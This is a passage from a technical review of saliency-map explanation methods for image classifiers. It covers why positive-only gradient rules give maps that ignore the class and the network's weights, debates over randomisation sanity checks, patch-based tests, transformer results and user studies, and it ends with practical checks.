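Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank 1 if the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. In a rank-1 matrix, all columns are multiples of a single column, so every starting signal comes out in the same direction. The class can then affect only the size and sign of the result, and rescaling the heatmap removes the size. The product's columns can be pictured as arrows within a cone. Each further multiplication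 replaces them with positive mixtures of themselves, which lie inside the cone, and the cone narrows.

Real convolutional layers converge more slowly than this because small filters mix only neighbouring positions. Later layers may still be able to brighten one region relative to another after the pattern within each region is fixed.

To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues sent two random signals backwards from a late layer and checked how closely their directions converged, using cosine similarity, where 1 means identical directions. They tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet images. Most of the modified rules, including Guided Backpropagation and RectGrad, reached at least 0.99. The signals did not converge under LRP-0 or DeepLIFT. They converged less on VGG-16 under a version of LRP that weights negative contributions heavily, but its maps were noisy.

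The theorem doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation or RectGrad. Whether these methods drop a signal depends on the signal itself, so no fixed matrix describes a step. Sixt and colleagues regard the failure of these methods as a different one and refer to Nie and colleagues for its explanation.

### Negative signals have to mix with positive ones

Negative entries can preserve the difference between classes, but they don't guarantee it. If the matrix in the example had the columns (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), the gap would double at each layer. With the columns (1.1, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.4), it would still halve.

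This fits the results for a common LRP rule that weights positive contributions by 2 and negative ones by −1. Sixt and colleagues found that the rule still converges. In Gibaru and Nyiri's version, 20% of the relevance in the maps was negative, yet the maps for the top two classes had a correlation of 1.00.

DeepLIFT shows that the interaction between positive and negative signals also matters. It compares the network's response to an image with its response to a reference, such as a blurred copy, and traces the difference back to the pixels. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately but lets one become the other, so negative relevance that passes through a negative weight is added to the positive relevance. Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, so that positive relevance used only positive weights and negative relevance only negative ones. The modified DeepLIFT still carried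 negative signals, yet it converged like positive-only LRP. This ablation is the best evidence for their account because it reproduces the failure by changing one feature of a method that otherwise passes. It also refines the 2020 diagnosis by showing that a method can keep every negative signal and still fail if those signals never cancel positive ones.

More recently, Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomised the last three layers of VGG-16 and correlated the saliency maps from before and after. The correlation was 0.274 for DeepLIFT and 0.999 for DeconvNet. They also rewrote VGG-16 as the difference between two networks without negative weights. On this version, LRP gave a correlation of about 1.00, while two methods that subtract an offset from the non-negative gradients at each layer gave correlations from 0.10 to 0.73. On a measure of visual structure, however,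 DeepLIFT's maps changed less than DeconvNet's.

Many users of LRP combine several rules. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that applying different rules to different layers produces more faithful maps than any one rule. Sixt and colleagues tested a mixture that used LRP-0 in the fully connected layers and a positive-leaning rule in the convolutional ones. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but mostly by making some areas brighter or dimmer, while the details stayed the same. The mixture did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has only one fully connected layer.

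### Maps as a record of the input

Nie and colleagues explain Guided Backpropagation but not LRP, while Sixt and colleagues explain LRP but not Guided Backpropagation. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) proposes one explanation for both methods and for RectGrad. All three remove terms from the ordinary gradient in a way that makes the signal agree more closely with the layer's activations, which Zheng and colleagues call a negative filtering rule.

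Their first theorem extends the result of Nie and colleagues to random weights that don't follow a normal distribution. If a network has one hidden layer, enough filters, and random weights that favour no direction, any negative filtering rule approximately returns the input. The second theorem concerns deeper networks. If a layer's filters are at right angles to one another and equally long, a signal that matches the layer's activations yields a map at least as close to the input as a signal with random entries does. Agreement at one layer thus promotes agreement at the next. This still happens when the top layers have random weights, so randomizing them barely changes the maps.

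In VGG-16, the map became more similar to the image as Zheng and colleagues applied the rules to more layers. The similarity was lower with trained weights, which also meet the theorem's conditions less well.

In their most distinctive experiment, Zheng and colleagues removed weights instead of randomising them. In a fully connected layer they kept the connections from only 0.25% of the input units, and in convolutional layers they kept only the first row and column of each filter. The maps then lost much of their content. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence against the theory of Sixt and colleagues, which they read as predicting that no change to the top layers can affect the maps. The test is less decisive than that, because a matrix of mostly zeros can easily have zero columns or columns at right angles, and Sixt and colleagues' theorem explicitly excludes limits of that kind. The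 experiment does show that maps insensitive to random weights can still be sensitive to other changes in the weights.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the maps show which input information the network uses, not how important each pixel is. They thereby concede the central point of the critique, since such a map can't show a user how much a pixel counted for "dog" rather than "cat". They dispute the stronger claim, in the 2020 paper's conclusion, that the maps recover image features regardless of the model. VGG-16 returns nearly the whole picture when its weights are random, but after training, its map of a bird keeps the bird's edges and loses the leaves and branches behind it, so what the network has learned does affect the map.

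Zheng and colleagues also fed Guided Backpropagation maps back into a ResNet-18 trained on small photographs. When a map alone led to nearly the same decision as the full image, the original prediction was more likely to be correct. The maps therefore contain information relevant to the network's performance. But "information the network uses" is a broad category, since it includes almost the entire image even for a network with random weights, whose predictions are meaningless.

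## Does failing these tests make a saliency map untrustworthy?

The case against positive gradients is an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A faithful saliency map must differ between classes.
2. It must change when someone randomises the network's weights.
3. Maps from methods that drop or flip negative gradients do neither.
4. Therefore, these maps do not explain the network's prediction.

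The third premise fits some methods better than others. Maps from Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP barely depend on the class, while GradCAM++ maps depend on it to some extent. The first two premises are claims about every faithful map, and researchers have challenged both.

### Can a faithful map be the same for two classes?

If a network uses the same features for two classes, a faithful method will highlight them for both. In *Do Explanations Explain?*, Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022) accept this and require the maps for two outputs to differ only if different features contribute to those outputs. They note that ordinary photographs can't guarantee that the contributing features differ.

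The max-min correlation reduces the problem by comparing the most and least likely classes, but it doesn't remove it. The dog that raises the "dog" score may also be what makes "airliner" the least likely class, so it would matter to both scores, in opposite directions. Taking absolute values may therefore be defensible, since a FullGrad map that highlights the dog for both classes could be right about where the important pixels are, provided nobody reads it as evidence for either class. This defence doesn't extend to dropping negative gradients, because GradCAM++ and Guided Backpropagation are meant to show what raises a score, and the dog doesn't raise the score for "airliner".

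To test this properly, experimenters need images in which they control what affects each output. Khakzar and colleagues start with random noise and adjust the pixels of a small patch, leaving the network unchanged, until the patch has the effect they want. They move the patch around during this process so that its effect doesn't depend on its position. They use such patches in three tests of whether a map highlights the right thing:

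- Null feature: one patch raises output A. A second patch raises output B but leaves A unchanged, whether or not the first patch is present. The map for A should ignore the second patch.
- Two patches: one patch raises A and the other raises B, and removing either leaves the other's output unchanged. The highlighted area should move when the explained output changes. The score measures the overlap between the two maps, from 0 to 1.
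- One patch: the only patch raises A and has no effect on B, so the map for B should not highlight it. The score is the correlation, across images, between how strongly the two maps highlight the patch.

Lower scores are better in all three tests.

| Method | Null feature | Two patches | One patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM | 0.135 | 0.176 | 0.050 |
| GradCAM++ | 0.452 | 0.469 | 0.845 |
| Plain gradient | 0.835 | 0.469 | 0.684 |
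| FullGrad | 1.00 | 0.931 | 0.951 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.704 | 0.555 | 0.979 |

GradCAM, GradCAM++ and FullGrad rank in the same order as in the 2020 paper. The null-feature test also weakens the defence of absolute values, because FullGrad highlights the second patch even though that patch neither raises nor lowers output A.

The null-feature scores are safer to read as a ranking than as percentages. Khakzar and colleagues define the score as the null patch's attribution relative to the total. As percentages, FullGrad's score of 1.00 would mean that its whole map lay on the null patch, and DeepSHAP's 1.03 would mean that more than 100% of its map did.

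The tests also support the warning about early layers. On a ResNet, GradCAM++ has a two-patch score of 0.469 at layer 4, the deepest of the four layers tested, and 0.977 at layer 1. Its layer 1 maps for the two outputs are therefore almost identical.

The plain gradient's results complicate the 2020 diagnosis. The method doesn't filter signals by sign during backpropagation, yet it does worse than Guided Backpropagation in the null-feature test and ties with GradCAM++ in the two-patch test. Khakzar and colleagues suspect that backpropagation itself causes the problem, particularly the gradients of the early layers. The definition of a null feature may also put the gradient at a disadvantage. A patch is null if removing it leaves the output unchanged, but a gradient measures the effect of a small change, and that effect can be substantial even when removing the whole patch makes no difference.

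A method can fail these tests even if it doesn't use gradients as its explanation. Extremal Perturbation searches for the smallest region of an image that preserves a prediction. It has the best scores in the null-feature and two-patch tests, at 0.047 and 0.039, but scores 0.759 in the one-patch test. Khakzar and colleagues think it selects the only predictive feature in the image, even when that feature belongs to another class. So class insensitivity alone doesn't show that a method has discarded the signs of its gradients.

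A good score can also be misleading. In another test, either of two patches is enough to produce the output, so a good map should highlight both. Guided Backpropagation scores best, with 0.703 compared to GradCAM's 0.243 (higher is better here). Khakzar and colleagues caution that this doesn't mean it divides credit fairly between the two patches, since it also highlights patches that contribute nothing.

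### Must a map change when the weights do?

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that an explanation should depend on the weights. But they object to ranking methods by the usual parameter randomisation test, which starts at the last layer. Several of them helped develop LRP, one of the methods that score poorly on it.

They began with a conflict between two kinds of test. They blurred the 30 highest-rated regions in each map and measured how much the outputs of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and EfficientNet-B0 fell. Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient, gradient multiplied by input, and Integrated Gradients. The ranking was very different under randomisation, where Guided Backpropagation did worse than all three gradient methods.

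They trace part of the conflict to noise. Experimenters often compare maps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

Here σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two maps within a small window, σ_AB is their covariance and C is a small constant. If both variances are 1 and C is 0.01, a covariance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.50, while a covariance of zero gives 0.005. Two unrelated noisy maps have a covariance of about zero, so a noisy map appears highly sensitive to the weights, and gradients in ReLU networks behave much like noise.

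The conflict also arises partly because randomising the upper layers leaves the lower layers' activations unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, randomising the layers above them can't make that surface affect the output. Large activations also tend to remain influential after randomisation. Binder and colleagues compare two groups of activations that feed into a unit through random weights, with every value in one group at least K times as large as any in the other. For groups of equal size and K = 10, their formula gives a probability of about 3% that the smaller activations contribute more.

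Networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, change even less. Adebayo and colleagues had proposed a version of the test that randomises one layer at a time. When Binder and colleagues applied it to a late layer of a ResNet-34, the LRP map barely changed. That was the right result, because the network's output had barely changed either, and its class scores stayed correlated with the originals.

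These objections weaken some of the 2020 evidence more than the rest. Plain gradients and LRP-0 are noisy, so noise may account for some of their apparent advantage over Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP. Noise is much less likely to explain the difference between GradCAM and GradCAM_Pos, because both produce smooth, coarse maps from the same activations.

The argument about large activations concerns the size of their contributions, not the sign. Random weights can turn a strongly active feature from evidence for "dog" into evidence against it, and only a signed map can show this reversal. Binder and colleagues themselves say the problem is worst when experimenters compare absolute values. Preserved learning also doesn't explain a map that still resembles the photograph once every layer of VGG-16 is random, since no learned weights remain and VGG-16 has no skip connections.

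The occlusion results don't establish that LRP's maps are trustworthy either, because any map that covers the main object scores well. Zheng and colleagues attribute both the good occlusion scores and the insensitivity to random weights to the maps' resemblance to the input.

Binder and colleagues conclude that researchers should use randomisation only as a yes-or-no check, and even a "no" needs careful interpretation. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) found that multiplying a map by the input carries the image's structure into the map whatever the model's weights are. A method can therefore fail because of this multiplication rather than because of how it treats gradients.

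The choice of task also affects the test results. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld joined pairs of photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the object from one group of classes. Guided Backpropagation highlighted both photographs when the network's weights were random, but only the espresso after training. Its maps can therefore depend on what a network has learned. This doesn't show that they are class-sensitive, because after this training the baboon may not affect the network's score for any class.

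### Attempts to repair the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues propose two new versions of the test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024). Leander Weber and his co-author Sebastian Lapuschkin also worked on the 2022 objection.

The smooth version of the test averages the maps of 50 slightly noisy copies of an image before making the comparison. Hedström and colleagues also randomised the layers from first to last. Gradient methods then looked less sensitive to the weights, while the results for Guided Backpropagation and positive-only LRP hardly changed. But the largest difference in SSIM between methods fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. So the noise that averaging removes explains only a small part of the gap between methods.

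The efficient version compares a map's complexity before and after randomising the whole network:

score = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

Here ξ is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how varied they are. Guided Backpropagation now ranks above the gradient methods, possibly because its maps show more of the picture when the network is random. That would raise the score without making the maps any more specific to a class.

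The new versions of the tests are not clearly reliable. GradCAM and some other methods occasionally rank below random attribution in the efficient version. Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests for consistency on a scale from 0 to 1. On VGG-16, the efficient version scored between 0.548 and 0.651, compared with 0.523 to 0.650 for the original. Every method's saliency maps changed at least somewhat with the weights, so all the methods passed the yes-or-no check, but they all scored poorly in absolute terms.

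Another approach is to change the maps. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) introduces competition between classes, which uses the gradients of all the class scores and sets irrelevant features to zero. With this addition, both LRP and gradient × input pass Adebayo and colleagues' tests.

### Evidence from newer networks

The measurements in the 2020 paper come from VGG-16. Later results on ResNets suggest the problem isn't limited to that network, but ResNets are convolutional too. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches, represent each patch as a list of numbers called a token, and use a mechanism called attention to exchange information between tokens.

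To apply GradCAM or GradCAM++ to a transformer, researchers arrange the tokens in a grid and treat each entry in the token vectors as a channel. Unlike activations after a ReLU, these entries can be negative, so a positive weight doesn't guarantee a positive contribution to the map. The ReLU on the gradients normally keeps the GradCAM++ coefficients stable, but they can become very large if a channel's activations have a negative sum.

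This may contribute to GradCAM++'s collapse on transformers in which every token can exchange information with every other. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) reported the collapse in a comparison of 13 methods on eight convolutional and transformer networks. The two CAM methods, GradCAM and GradCAM++, scored highest at locating objects within boxes on most of the networks, but a stricter check against pixel-level outlines showed that this was mostly because the box test was too easy. Rankings from convolutional networks did not transfer reliably to transformers. The benchmark covers faithfulness, localisation, robustness, complexity and computational efficiency, but not class sensitivity, so it can't show whether positive-only rules still ignore the class.

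Keeping the sign of the gradients doesn't guarantee a reliable map on transformers either. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that GradCAM fails on transformers with linear attention, which takes less computation than standard attention, and that none of the earlier methods it evaluates is reliable on every family of transformers.

The most direct recent case for negative contributions comes from Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*. Their method, BiCAM, applies no ReLU at any stage. In a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, its map for "tusker" marks the elephant as positive and the zebra as negative, and the map for "zebra" reverses this. They also removed patches in order of importance, from images containing two classes, and compared the damage from removing the most and least important patches first:

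| Method | Faithfulness on VOC 2012 (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| BiCAM | 0.4626 |
| AG-CAM | 0.4270 |
| LRP-based method | 0.4030 |
| Attention Rollout | 0.1481 |

These results don't isolate the effect of the sign, because BiCAM also differs from the methods it was compared with in the layers it uses and in how it smooths attention. Su and Luo did not test BiCAM with a ReLU added. Changing the smoothing alone cut BiCAM's overlap with the labelled objects from 0.370 to 0.105.

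Su and Luo observe that methods for transformers still mostly use positive relevance or absolute size. Hila Chefer and colleagues' adaptation of LRP for transformers, which doesn't preserve signs, remains a standard point of comparison, for instance in *DAVE* (2026). Medical researchers also still use GradCAM variants. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, describes HiResCAM, which multiplies gradients and activations position by position instead of averaging the gradients first.

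### What viewers find convincing

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested whether GradCAM++ inspires more trust than GradCAM. Thirteen people with no knowledge of deep learning viewed 250 images from five classes that VGG-16 recognised especially well. For each image, they knew the class and saw one map from each method, without knowing which was which. They could vote for either map or for "same". Each image was worth one point, divided according to the votes. GradCAM++ received 109.69 points, GradCAM 56.08 and "same" 84.23.

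Chattopadhyay and colleagues asked participants which map best described the object in the image, and they take the answers as strong evidence of greater trust in the network. But people can answer that question without knowing anything about the network, and they would probably have chosen a hand-drawn outline of the object over any of the maps.

In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) showed participants a photograph of an animal with four saliency maps, one for each of VGG-16's four most likely classes, and asked them to pick the map for the true class. Participants picked correctly 43.9% of the time with GradCAM and 23.7% with FullGrad, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

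In another survey, participants saw maps for five photographs of one bird species and rated how strongly they agreed that the maps focused on similar parts. FullGrad had the highest average rating, 4.51 out of 5, and GradCAM had the lowest, 3.22.

FullGrad's two results would both make sense if its maps mostly follow the visible animal. Such maps would look alike across photographs of similar birds and across the four classes for a single photograph, leaving participants to guess. Samuel and colleagues suggest that fine detail may have confused people, which could also explain the low accuracy. The study was small, with about 20 to 25 responses per survey, and GradCAM's 43.9% is also low. Some of the four classes may have shared features, which would make even faithful maps hard to tell apart.

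Viewers can see the photograph but not the network's calculation, so they tend to judge a map by how well it matches what they recognise in the photograph. Discarding negative gradients often improves that match. This is most dangerous when people use maps to support a decision. Chaszczewicz (2023), in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?*, cites a survey in which clinicians described explainability as a way to justify their clinical decisions. A map that ignores the class would justify a wrong diagnosis as convincingly as the right one.

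### Checks before relying on a map

A practitioner should first compare the maps for the predicted class, the runner-up and the least likely class. If the maps are the same, they can't explain the choice between those classes. It is also worth checking whether software labelled "GradCAM" applies a ReLU to the gradients.

The next step is to randomise all the weights and make the map again, keeping the signs of its values if the method provides them. If the map stays the same, it is not evidence of what the network has learned, but a change by itself proves little.

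Blurring the highlighted area gives more specific evidence if the practitioner also records the scores of rival classes. If a map explains why the network chose "dog" over "cat", blurring the highlighted area should narrow the gap between the two scores more than blurring an equally large area elsewhere. Joined photographs like Yona and Greenfeld's provide another check, because the experimenter knows which half determines the answer.

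All these checks should use the network and the kind of images that the practitioner will work with. As Chaszczewicz argues, passing or failing a test depends on the combination of method, network and task, so a result from one setting doesn't show that a method can be trusted in another.
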